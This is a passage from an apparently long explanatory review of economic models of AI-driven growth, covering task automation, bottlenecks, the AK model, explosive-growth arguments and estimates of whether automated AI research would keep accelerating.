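The estimates also come from a period of gradual change, and σ may not be constant. A hospital with free, unlimited diagnosis and too few nurses might reorganise care so that it needed less nursing, which would mean a higher σ. Matt Clancy, an economist quoted in AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction*, points out that ten years of 20 percent growth would equal about 90 years of ordinary progress. He doubts that growth models can be extrapolated that far, and his doubt also applies to models that predict slow growth. Most importantly, σ does not measure how quickly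 machines will take over the remaining tasks.

### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the American private business sector from 1950 to 2023, as well as in agriculture and four industries, including computers and software. No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, on average, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

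Combining this with the national accounts, Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. They also find that if machines had improved just as quickly but had taken on no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth, because the improvements would have been confined to a shrinking part of the economy.

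These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. When Jones and Tonetti halve the estimated pace of automation, the machines' lead falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. They call the paper preliminary and plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

Their pace of automation can be put into the formula from the worked example. If machines take over a fraction $f$ of the remaining human tasks every year, and workers move, output per worker grows at the rate

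$$g = (1-f)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}} - 1$$

With σ at 0.3 and $f$ at 1.7 percent, growth is 2.5 percent a year, close to the historical US rate. Growth of 10 percent would require an $f$ of about 6.5 percent, nearly four times the historical pace, and growth of 30 percent would require about 17 percent, ten times that pace. The fastest sectors in the study, computers and software, reached an $f$ of 3 to 4 percent.

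### Simulating the future

Jones and Tonetti first ask how much the economy would gain today if AI did certain tasks perfectly and for free while everything else stayed the same. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP. Unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3. If AI did all cognitive work, which they assume earns half of all labour income, or a third of GDP, then GDP would rise by just under 20 percent with σ at 0.3.

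These figures are so low partly because nobody in the exercise changes jobs. If the displaced office workers moved into the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already doing it, the same formula would give a gain of about 48 percent. The exercise also keeps the list of automated tasks fixed, although unlimited software would presumably include software that runs robots.

In the main simulations, the list of automated tasks can grow. New ideas improve the machines, better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, and part of the extra output funds more research. Jones and Tonetti run this version of the model with two sets of numbers.

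In the first scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of the private business sector. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about the distant future: that machines eventually do everything, that the human share of tasks shrinks forever without reaching zero, and that 3 percent of tasks always need people. The results are practically identical for the next 75 years under all three.

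In the second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, about twice the actual American rate, so the scenario begins with a jump. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is an artefact of the mathematics, but the date is useful because it marks when the model breaks down. Jones and Tonetti regard the two scenarios as extremes and expect something in between.

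In the cases where 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their work at this rate, which they chose by introspection.

The slow scenario is less reassuring about the long run than it looks. Where the human share of tasks shrinks forever without reaching zero, growth eventually settles at

$$g = \frac{\Phi n}{1-\Phi}$$

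where $n$ is population growth, set at 1 percent, and $\Phi$ measures how strongly ideas, automation and output reinforce one another. Jones and Tonetti calculate that $\Phi$ is 0.95, which gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year. The economy takes centuries to get there. If $\Phi$ were 0.9, the long-run rate would be 9 percent, and at any value above 1 growth would explode. Since $\Phi$ depends on σ and on ChatGPT's estimate of past automation, nobody can know it to within a few hundredths.

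### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Some people at AI companies expect much faster growth within a few years. Dario Amodei has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, for example. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, answer "probably not". They expect AI's abilities to keep improving explosively, and they concede that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth. In fact, they say, an undergraduate growth model will produce it with innocuous-looking numbers, because automation lets capital take the place of scarce labour. But they argue that five assumptions would all have to hold:

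1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

The first is a claim about β, and the second repeats Baumol's argument. Moll and Imas expect spending to shift towards messy jobs, services that people value for the human relationship, and goods that need scarce physical inputs. Ian Goldin of Oxford, writing in The Korea Times, expects AI to have little effect on productivity in child and elderly care, construction and hospitality. He adds that if AI helps people with chronic diseases live longer, more of the workforce will have to care for the old.

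The third assumption concerns demand. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas discusses the writer Martin Ford's argument that a mass-market economy must decline once machines take most jobs, since workers are also the customers. The argument is incomplete, because the income that workers lose goes to whoever owns the machines. Demand falls short only if the owners neither spend nor invest that income, though they may well hesitate to build factories for customers who have no wages.

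Jones's essay gives a reason to take the fourth assumption seriously. He argues that a system with weak links is also easy to damage, since breaking a single link can do a lot of harm. A malicious user could direct an AI that is superhuman at programming against the financial system or a virology lab. Weak links could therefore delay the benefits of AI and make some of its dangers arrive sooner.

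Double-digit growth probably doesn't need all five assumptions. Suppose machines automate half of the remaining human tasks within ten years, and σ is 0.3. By the formula above, output per worker grows 2.7-fold, or more than 10 percent a year, even if research doesn't speed up. The assumptions are also related. AI that could quickly automate the whole economy could probably do much of the research too, so requiring all five is less demanding than it sounds.

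Moll and Imas suggest that growth of 4 to 5 percent a year is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They stress that this isn't a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous, although Moll has bet money against growth of 15 percent or more in any year through 2033. Their baseline would roughly double income in 15 years, far more than Acemoglu forecasts. Growth would start from 2 percent and rise gradually, so it would have to go well above 5 percent later to double income in that time.

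### Automating the bottlenecks

Critics of the weak-links view reply that machines will take over the bottleneck tasks too. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that improves work on every task. He argues that inventors would instead concentrate on the bottlenecks, because they would earn the most there. The worked example supports him, since once half the tasks are free, all income goes to the people doing the other half, and a machine that could do their work would be extremely valuable.

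Coey also objects that the model treats each task as something either a person or a machine does, so AI never makes a person better at a bottleneck task. He objects, too, that it leaves out digital workers, meaning AI systems that do human work and that firms can increase the number of by investing in them. He admits that it's much easier to suggest such changes than to model them.

Some researchers have built models in which bottlenecks matter but growth still accelerates sharply. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Davidson and others finds that runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *AI and explosive growth redux*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes the organisation's simulation model, GATE, whose default settings correspond to a σ of about 0.6. With those settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has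 automated only 30 percent of tasks, though growth above 30 percent requires 50 to 70 percent of tasks to be automated. The simple formula gives a similar result. Automating 30 percent of tasks with σ at 0.6 multiplies output by 2.4, and if that takes five years, growth averages about 20 percent a year.

Both camps therefore assume a σ below 1 and differ mainly over the speed of automation. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor puts Jones's fastest scenario at 13 percent growth by 2040. He expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come earlier. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules it out.

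High pay for a bottleneck task is a reason to automate it but doesn't make it easier to automate. The last tasks left to humans will tend to be the ones machines are worst at. Jones and Tonetti's examples include running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Growth also faces limits other than hard-to-automate tasks. Better machines don't create more land or make a patient respond to a drug sooner, and some customers will want a human however good the alternative is.

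Even permanent limits of this kind leave a lot of room for growth. By a count made with ChatGPT, people still do 19 percent of tasks in American business. Suppose that share falls to 5 percent and never goes lower. If σ is 0.3, machines are unlimited and workers can move freely, output per worker would eventually reach nearly seven times today's level. If that took 60 years, growth would average about 3 percent a year, and if it took 15 years, nearly 14 percent.

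## The view that full automation would make growth explosive

Over the last two centuries, labour has been the one major input that an economy couldn't produce more of by investing. AI might change that. If machines could eventually do every task, the supply of workers would no longer limit output. Standard growth theory predicts that growth would then be much faster, and some versions predict that it would keep accelerating.

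### Why labour limits growth

An economy can accumulate capital by turning part of its output into machines, buildings and computers, but it can't add workers in the same way, because their number depends on how many children people have. Extra capital therefore brings diminishing returns, as when a firm with one driver gains little from buying a second lorry.

Take an economy in which capital earns a third of income and output follows

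$$Y = K^{1/3} L^{2/3}$$

Doubling capital $K$ alone raises output by only 26 percent, while doubling both capital and labour $L$ doubles output. If people save 30 percent of output and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year, capital grows until it is worth six years of output. All investment then goes towards replacing worn-out capital, and growth stops unless the workforce grows or technology improves.

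In a 2026 slide presentation, Anton Korinek argues that land was the bottleneck before the industrial revolution, while labour was reproducible because populations grew when there was more food. Labour became the bottleneck in the industrial age. With sufficiently capable AI, he argues, both capital and labour would be reproducible.

### When capital can do all the work

If machines can do everything people do, building more machines also adds workers. Diminishing returns disappear, and in the long run output is simply proportional to capital:

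$$Y = AK$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, which in this model equals the output that a unit of capital produces in a year. Each year the economy invests a share $s$ of its output and loses a share $\delta$ of its capital, so capital and output both grow at the rate

$$g = sA - \delta$$

The table gives growth rates for $s$ = 0.3 and $\delta$ = 0.05.

| $A$ | Time for a machine to produce its own cost | Annual growth |
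|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 6 years | 0% |
| 1/3 | 3 years | 5% |
| 1/2 | 2 years | 10% |
| 1 | 1 year | 25% |
| 1.17 | 10 months | 30% |

How fast a fully automated economy grows depends on how quickly machines produce output worth what they cost. If they take three years, the economy grows only 5 percent a year. Explosive growth requires machines that do it in about ten months.

The saving rate matters just as much. In simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, a fully automated economy settles at 18 percent growth a year. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) uses that figure as its benchmark and explains how it arises. Korinek and Suh set $A$ at 0.5 and depreciation at 10 percent, and households in their model choose to invest 56 percent of output because returns are so high. If they invested only 25 percent, the same economy would grow at 2.5 percent.

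Nobody knows what $A$ would be. Latham-Proença says he has no credible estimate of it for a capital stock of robots, data centres, power systems, factories and mines that has to reproduce itself. Today's ratio of output to capital is a poor guide, since people's work contributes to that output.

$A$ would probably also rise as machines improved. If it rose from 1/3 by 1.3 percent a year, growth would take about 97 years to climb from 5 to 30 percent, or about 26 years if $A$ rose by 5 percent a year.

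### Automating production, research or both

Trammell and Korinek's 2026 review in the *Annual Review of Economics* distinguishes between two effects of automation. Automating production lets machines reproduce themselves, and automating research lets them improve themselves.

Trammell and Korinek find that when machines can do all production, growth speeds up dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, even if people still do all the research. Labour's share of income falls towards zero. If machines also improve at a steady rate, the growth rate keeps rising. People might save less as they get richer, but under the usual assumptions about preferences, saving can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

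Korinek and Suh showed that this result also holds when machines can't do every task, as long as there are too few machines to do all the tasks they could do. People still do some of those tasks, so each new machine frees someone to move to a task that machines can't do. This relieves the bottleneck almost as if the machine did that task itself. The argument assumes that workers can make the move.

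Full automation does not require a breakthrough that makes robots cheap. If a machine that can do all human work can be built at any price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. In Trammell and Korinek's model, firms start to build such robots once capital per worker exceeds a certain fraction of the robot's price. That fraction is one half if capital earns a third of income. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put the American capital stock at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, or about $424,000 per worker. By this rule, a machine that could do any worker's job would already pay for itself at a price of about $850,000, leaving aside running costs. No such machine exists at any price, so the main obstacle today is technical capability.

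In a milder case, machines can build other machines but are poor at producing what people consume. Capital might grow at 25 percent a year while consumption, which would still need human labour, grew at only about 8 percent. Labour could keep a constant share of income only if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour in producing consumer goods were exactly 1.

Automating research alone has a less certain effect. One prominent estimate for the American economy puts $\lambda/\beta$, the ratio that links research input to long-run growth in semi-endogenous theory, at about one third. With that value and a population growing at 1 percent a year, fully automated research might cause a large burst of growth in technology, but would raise its long-run growth rate only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. Estimates of the ratio for software and computer chips, covered in the next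 section, are much higher.

The two kinds of automation reinforce each other. Let the exponent $\alpha$ measure how strongly output responds to capital, and let capital serve as the research input:

$$Y \propto A K^{\alpha}, \qquad g_A \propto \frac{K^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

If capital stays in proportion to output, the first relation makes $K$ proportional to $A^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. Substituting this into the second gives

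$$g_A \propto A^{\frac{\lambda}{1-\alpha} - \beta}$$

The exponent is positive if $\alpha + \lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1, and better technology then makes technology grow faster. With $\lambda/\beta$ at one third, $\alpha$ has to be above two thirds. It is now only about one third, because labour does much of the work. Full automation would bring it close to 1, so the condition would hold even if $\lambda/\beta$ were well below one third. Growth would then be hyperbolic, meaning that each doubling of output takes less time than the one before.

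This is the first of Erdil and Besiroglu's three main arguments for explosive growth. It is the most robust, because it works even if ideas get harder to find as quickly as past data suggest. But it assumes that the research formula will still hold when machines do the research, and that nothing else becomes scarce.

### Land, energy and materials

Land, energy and minerals are obvious candidates for the next bottleneck. Nobody can accumulate land by investing, so it could limit growth much as labour does now. If natural resources earn a constant share of income, long-run growth equals TFP growth divided by the income share of all inputs that can't be accumulated. The table uses TFP growth of 1.3 percent a year.

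| Income share of inputs that can't be accumulated | Long-run growth |
|---|---|
| 67% (roughly today's economy, almost all of it labour) | 2% |
| 20% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 5% | 26% |

Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' current share of income below 5 percent. At that share, automating production would raise growth more than tenfold, even if land stayed fixed and research didn't speed up.

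There is also a good deal of physical room for growth. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. They also note that built-up areas cover only 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even if output needed built-up land in fixed proportion, it could grow 67-fold, which would take 16 years at 30 percent a year.

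But the growth rates in the table depend heavily on the 5 percent figure. If resources became scarce relative to machines and rose to 20 percent of income, growth would be 6.5 percent instead of 26. Trammell and Korinek report that energy is often hard to replace with other inputs in the short run and easier to replace in the long run. Explosive growth would multiply the economy within a few years, so the short-run estimates may be the relevant ones. Sunlight is abundant, but using it requires building panels, grids and mines first.

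Erdil and Besiroglu answer that economies have expanded physical capital quickly before. China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year, with single years near 15 percent. Growth of 30 percent would be double that peak, and they think AI could make it possible by helping to build things. But China was copying technology and buying equipment that already existed elsewhere. An economy at the frontier would have to develop new supply chains as it grew.

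### Growth over the last ten thousand years

Economic growth has not been steady over the long run, although 150 years of steady growth in the richest countries make a rate of 30 percent sound absurd. Davidson (2021) starts from this longer history in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, the report for Open Philanthropy that Benjamin Jones reviewed. In a summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson notes that the world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900. For most of the previous ten thousand years, growth was far slower, and it sped up over time.

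One explanation is that higher output used to increase the supply of labour. More food allowed populations to grow, more people had more ideas, and those ideas led to more food. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this loop in 1993 to explain population growth over the past million years. In his model, income per person stays near subsistence, so population grows as technology improves, and the growth rate rises with the number of people.

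In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the population, so each doubling takes half as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, and the formula reaches infinity after 2,000 years. David Roodman, then Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, found in 2020 that the historical record roughly follows a hyperbolic curve of this kind.

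The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, a change called the demographic transition. Output kept rising, but it no longer produced more people, and growth became steady. The theory therefore explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth since. Davidson argues that AI could restore the loop, because an economy could turn extra output into digital workers.

The argument is weakest on its data, because nobody took a census for most of the period and the early figures are reconstructions. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge a debate about how reliable these figures are and how well a smooth acceleration fits them. Two sudden jumps, one with farming and one with industrialisation, would also produce a curve that bends upwards. If growth came in jumps with separate causes, the past gives much less reason to expect that more workers alone would set off another. Some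 economists also think that institutions such as property rights mattered more than the number of people. Still, the record is good enough to show that the growth rate has changed by more than a factor of ten before, so today's rate isn't fixed.

### The price of a digital worker

Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument needs neither faster research nor ancient history. They take an ordinary growth model with fixed technology and let firms build AI workers that do what people do. Growth then exceeds 30 percent a year if the cost $c$ of an AI worker satisfies

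$$c \leq \$150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}$$

where $s$ is again the saving rate. To estimate the cost, they use a rough figure for the computation a human brain performs, $10^{15}$ operations a second. Hardware with that capacity cost about $15,000 at the prices they used, and the condition then holds if people save at least 20 percent of output, which is normal for many countries.

This estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If the brain performs ten times as many operations as assumed, the hardware costs $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produce. But Erdil and Besiroglu expect hardware prices to halve roughly every two and a half years, which would cut them sixteenfold in a decade. They also assume that the software will be as efficient as a brain and that equipment hardly wears out. If 30 percent of it wore out each year, people would have to save about 40 percent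 of output.

The bigger omission is the price of robots. Much work is physical, and Erdil and Besiroglu mention a price of about $100,000 for an industrial robot but leave it out of the calculation. If every AI worker needed such a robot, the required saving rate under the formula would be 83 percent of output. If only one in three did, it would be 45 percent. A robot that worked day and night could replace several people, and mass production would lower its price. But that price depends on motors, joints and sensors as well as chips, so the trend in computing costs is a poor guide to how fast it will fall.

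Physical work might also take longer to automate. Erdil and Besiroglu call this one of the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth. If full automation raised output 10,000-fold but took 80 years, growth would average 12 percent a year, well short of their threshold. They consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible transition, and the same rise over 40 years would average 26 percent a year. They doubt a slower transition because of estimates of how much more computing power full automation needs than the first economically important AI. Those estimates apply less well to robots that must learn in the real world, where experience is slow and expensive to collect.

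### Simulating the transition

Epoch AI built GATE to simulate how an economy gets from today's AI to full automation, and *GATE* (2025) explains how the model works. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research into better chips and software. More computing power lets developers train larger AI systems, and the size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. Additional computing power runs digital workers that do those tasks. The extra output then pays for more hardware.

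GATE includes several of the limits that sceptics stress. Tasks still done by humans are bottlenecks. Users can add a fixed input such as land, and choose whether displaced workers move to the remaining tasks or leave the workforce. As AI takes over more tasks, the simulated economy behaves more and more like the AK model.

Investing quickly also costs more than investing slowly. If $I$ is the capital that the economy adds in a year, the price of adding it is

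$$I \left(1 + \frac{a I}{2K}\right)$$

and the constant $a$ measures how hard it is to speed up construction. Putting this into the AK model shows how much it can matter. With $a$ at 3, chosen for illustration, an economy that would otherwise grow at 30 percent a year grows at about 20 percent.

GATE leaves out AI's effect on research outside computing, which makes its growth estimates too low. Epoch omitted this effect because it would often make growth hyperbolic, and the planner's problem has no sensible solution when future consumption is unlimited. Other simplifications raise the estimates. The planner takes the full benefit of research into account and, by default, knows in advance how much computing power each task will need, whereas real investors might hold back. The simulation also treats manual and mental work alike and ignores shortages of training data. Optional settings add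 uncertainty and underinvestment, but under all of them, enough computing power eventually automates every task. GATE can therefore show what would follow from full automation, but it provides no evidence that full automation will happen.

Latham-Proença's simpler model covers partial automation. It starts at 2 percent growth and reaches Korinek and Suh's 18 percent only with full automation. Growth rises to 7.7 percent if machines do half of the work that people now do, and to 12.1 percent if they do three quarters. These figures come from interpolating between the two endpoints and assume a σ of 1, so partial automation would raise growth less if σ were low.

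### Regulation and demand

Governments could keep people in some jobs that machines could do, for example by requiring a human doctor or judge. They could also restrict the training of large AI systems, which needs huge data centres that are hard to hide. Erdil and Besiroglu think that regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the first country to relax its rules would stand to gain a great deal and better algorithms would make limits on computing power harder to enforce. By the estimates they cite, the computing power needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, developers would need about 180 to 10,000 times less of it after ten years.

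Their historical comparison is with Britain, which from the 1780s tried to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country. Smugglers took out both, and the government gave up in the 1840s. The comparison supports their claim that useful technology is hard to contain. It is less useful for judging whether a country would limit the use of technology at home, where professional bodies, courts and safety regulators already decide who may do certain work. Even without a global agreement, those limits can slow growth in the countries that keep them.

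Consumers may also want some things only from other people. Computers play chess better than any human, yet people still watch human tournaments. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a pessimistic case in which a quarter of all work must stay human and σ is one third. Unlimited machines would still eventually raise output eightfold, and if that happened in under eight years, growth would average more than 30 percent a year over that period. The same arithmetic applies if people have to supervise AI because firms can't trust it to work alone.

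Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument, which they consider the weakest, is that a one-time rise can be explosive if it comes quickly. It assumes an unlimited supply of machines, but they estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers. Someone would have to build the rest, so the speed of the rise would again depend on how fast machines can build more machines.

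Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI arrives that can do most or all human work. They regard any probability below 20 percent as unreasonably low. Davidson, by their account, tentatively put the chance at 30 percent on a similar condition. Erdil and Besiroglu rate each of their nine objections as unlikely or very unlikely to succeed, but small obstacles add up. Five independent obstacles, each with a 15 percent chance of blocking explosive growth, would together block it 56 percent of the time. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the combined risk is lower because the obstacles aren't independent, and AI clever enough to get round one would probably get round others. They also warn against confidence in either direction, since economists are using the models to predict growth rates far beyond any they have been able to test them on.

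## Whether AI that does AI research would keep speeding up

AI developers may automate their own research long before machines can do all other work. The research is mostly digital, it has clear measures of success, and a developer that automates it gains an edge over its rivals. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Others doubt that an explosion would follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. If better AI speeds up research by more than the difficulty rises, improvements will arrive faster and faster. Otherwise AI will speed up progress only temporarily.

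Most of the recent work is about software, meaning the algorithms, data and code that developers use to build and run AI on a given stock of chips. Developers can use better software almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years to build.

### When progress accelerates

The semi-endogenous formula, in which $g_A$ is proportional to $R^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$, also applies here, with $A$ now standing for software efficiency. If $A$ doubles, developers need half as much computing power to reach the same level of ability.

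Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Research input $R$ is then proportional to $A$, which gives

$$g_A \propto A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

Progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and slows down if $\lambda$ is smaller. Researchers usually state this in terms of the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If $r$ is above 1, doubling cumulative research input more than doubles the automated workforce, so the next doubling comes sooner. If $r$ is below 1, the workforce grows too little to make up for the harder problems that remain.

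The table shows how long successive doublings of software efficiency would take, with $\beta$ set at 1. The first takes 4.5 months, the recent pace used by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

| Doubling | Months if $r$ = 1.4 | Months if $r$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| 4th | 2.0 | 6.8 |
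| 5th | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| 6th | 1.1 | 9.0 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 10.3 |
| 8th | 0.6 | 11.9 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 13.6 |
| All nine | 17 | 75 |

The middle column is close to Chan and colleagues' central case, in which progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. The formula reaches infinity after about 19 months, so it must stop applying before then.

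How quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference between $\lambda$ and $\beta$ as well as on their ratio. Chan and colleagues use averages of 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$. A $\lambda$ above 1 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. This is odd, because growth theorists normally expect $\lambda$ to be below 1. If $\lambda$ is 1 and $r$ is still 1.4, the tenfold speed-up takes just under two years.

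A value of $r$ below 1 doesn't rule out a large burst of progress either. Both columns start with today's research effort, but full automation would probably raise it sharply. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. If research effort rose only tenfold and $r$ were 0.8, progress would start out more than six times as fast as now and then slow down. It would return to today's pace after about two years, but by then software efficiency would have risen 10,000-fold, compared with about 50-fold at a constant pace.

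### Estimates of r

Nobody has measured $r$ with AI doing all the research, so the estimates rely on data from research done by humans. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compared how fast AI software was improving with how fast the number of researchers was growing. Eth and Davidson concluded that software was probably improving faster, which would put $r$ above 1.

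Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, later estimated $r$ for three fields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models was the highest and the only one whose 90 percent range lay entirely above 1. An earlier study of chess programs found 0.83. These values are far above the one third that economists have estimated for the American economy as a whole, but they are too close to 1 to show whether AI research would keep speeding up.

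The estimates may also be too high, because they come from years in which computing power grew very quickly. Researchers may have credited software with gains that came from hardware or depended on it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, fewer such gains would be available.

Other errors could push the estimates in either direction. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers using the names on published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, and including these would raise $r$. They also measure the efficiency of training, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on the efficiency of running a trained model.

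### More researchers and better ones

The formula treats a better AI as equivalent to more researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore applies the task model to AI research and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

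In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold research back, as in Baumol's cost disease. If only capability improves, a fixed number of automated researchers must divide their effort among more and more tasks.

Each kind of progress has its own version of $r$, and the smaller one decides the outcome. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of AI companies about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07. For capability he uses the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes half the time. His ratio is

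$$r_C = \frac{k \, s \, g_h}{(1-\sigma) \, g_R}$$

Here $g_h$ is the growth rate of the time horizon and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research staff. Software accounts for a share $s$ of 0.46 of the horizon's growth, and more computing power accounts for the rest. The number $k$ describes how quickly long tasks become rare. Tadepalli estimates it at 1.31 from 96 of METR's tasks, which means each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. With $\sigma$ at 0.61, the ratio is 3.45.

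Tadepalli then varied all the inputs over the ranges in the published evidence. Both ratios were above 1 in 49 percent of his simulations, though he says this figure is not a probability. The efficiency ratio was the lower one in 80 percent of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress affected the results more than all the other inputs combined. Sustained acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

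The result of 3.45 for capability may be less secure than it looks. Tadepalli assumes that an AI able to do METR's tasks of a given length can also do research tasks of that length. Success on benchmarks doesn't always carry over to real work, and choosing a research direction is harder to test than writing a program. If AI stays poor at such tasks, the human share of research won't shrink by 60 percent with every doubling.

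### Feedback through hardware and the economy

AI can also help design chips, and better chips can run more automated researchers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

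This changes the threshold, since a sector that would slow down on its own may accelerate as part of the network. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out the arithmetic. For software $S$ and hardware $H$, let $m_{SH}$ be the percentage by which software improvements speed up when hardware gets 1 percent better, and define the other links in the same way. A single sector accelerates if its link to itself is above 1. Two sectors that both fall short of 1 can still accelerate together if

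$$m_{SH} \times m_{HS} > (1 - m_{SS})(1 - m_{HH})$$

To take invented numbers, let software's link to itself be 0.8 and hardware's 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10. If the links between the two sectors are 0.4 and 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.12, and both accelerate. (For any number of sectors, the condition is that the largest eigenvalue of the table of links exceeds 1.)

Hardware research has had unusually high returns, which makes this loop important. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling chip density every two years took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research effort had therefore doubled roughly four times while density doubled about twenty times, or about five doublings of density for each doubling of research.

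In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to recent trends in AI, AI takes over all software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Taken literally, the simulation implies that growth then becomes infinite within six years.

But the simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, which AI has not yet achieved. The additional loops are also slow, because chip factories and data centres take years to build. The economic loop also depends on firms reinvesting what they earn, much as machines build more machines in the AK model. Hardware and economic growth may therefore do more to sustain an acceleration than to start one within months.

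### Whether the loop sustains itself today

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether AI progress already feeds on itself strongly enough to accelerate with a fixed number of people and chips. While people still do part of the research, the condition has three factors:

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The factor $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how much more capable AI becomes when software gets more efficient, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ measures how much more capable AI adds to research effort. If AI did all the research and effort rose in proportion to efficiency, their product would be 1 and the condition would simplify to $r > 1$.

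Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ at 1, because both software efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, each added point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 percent.

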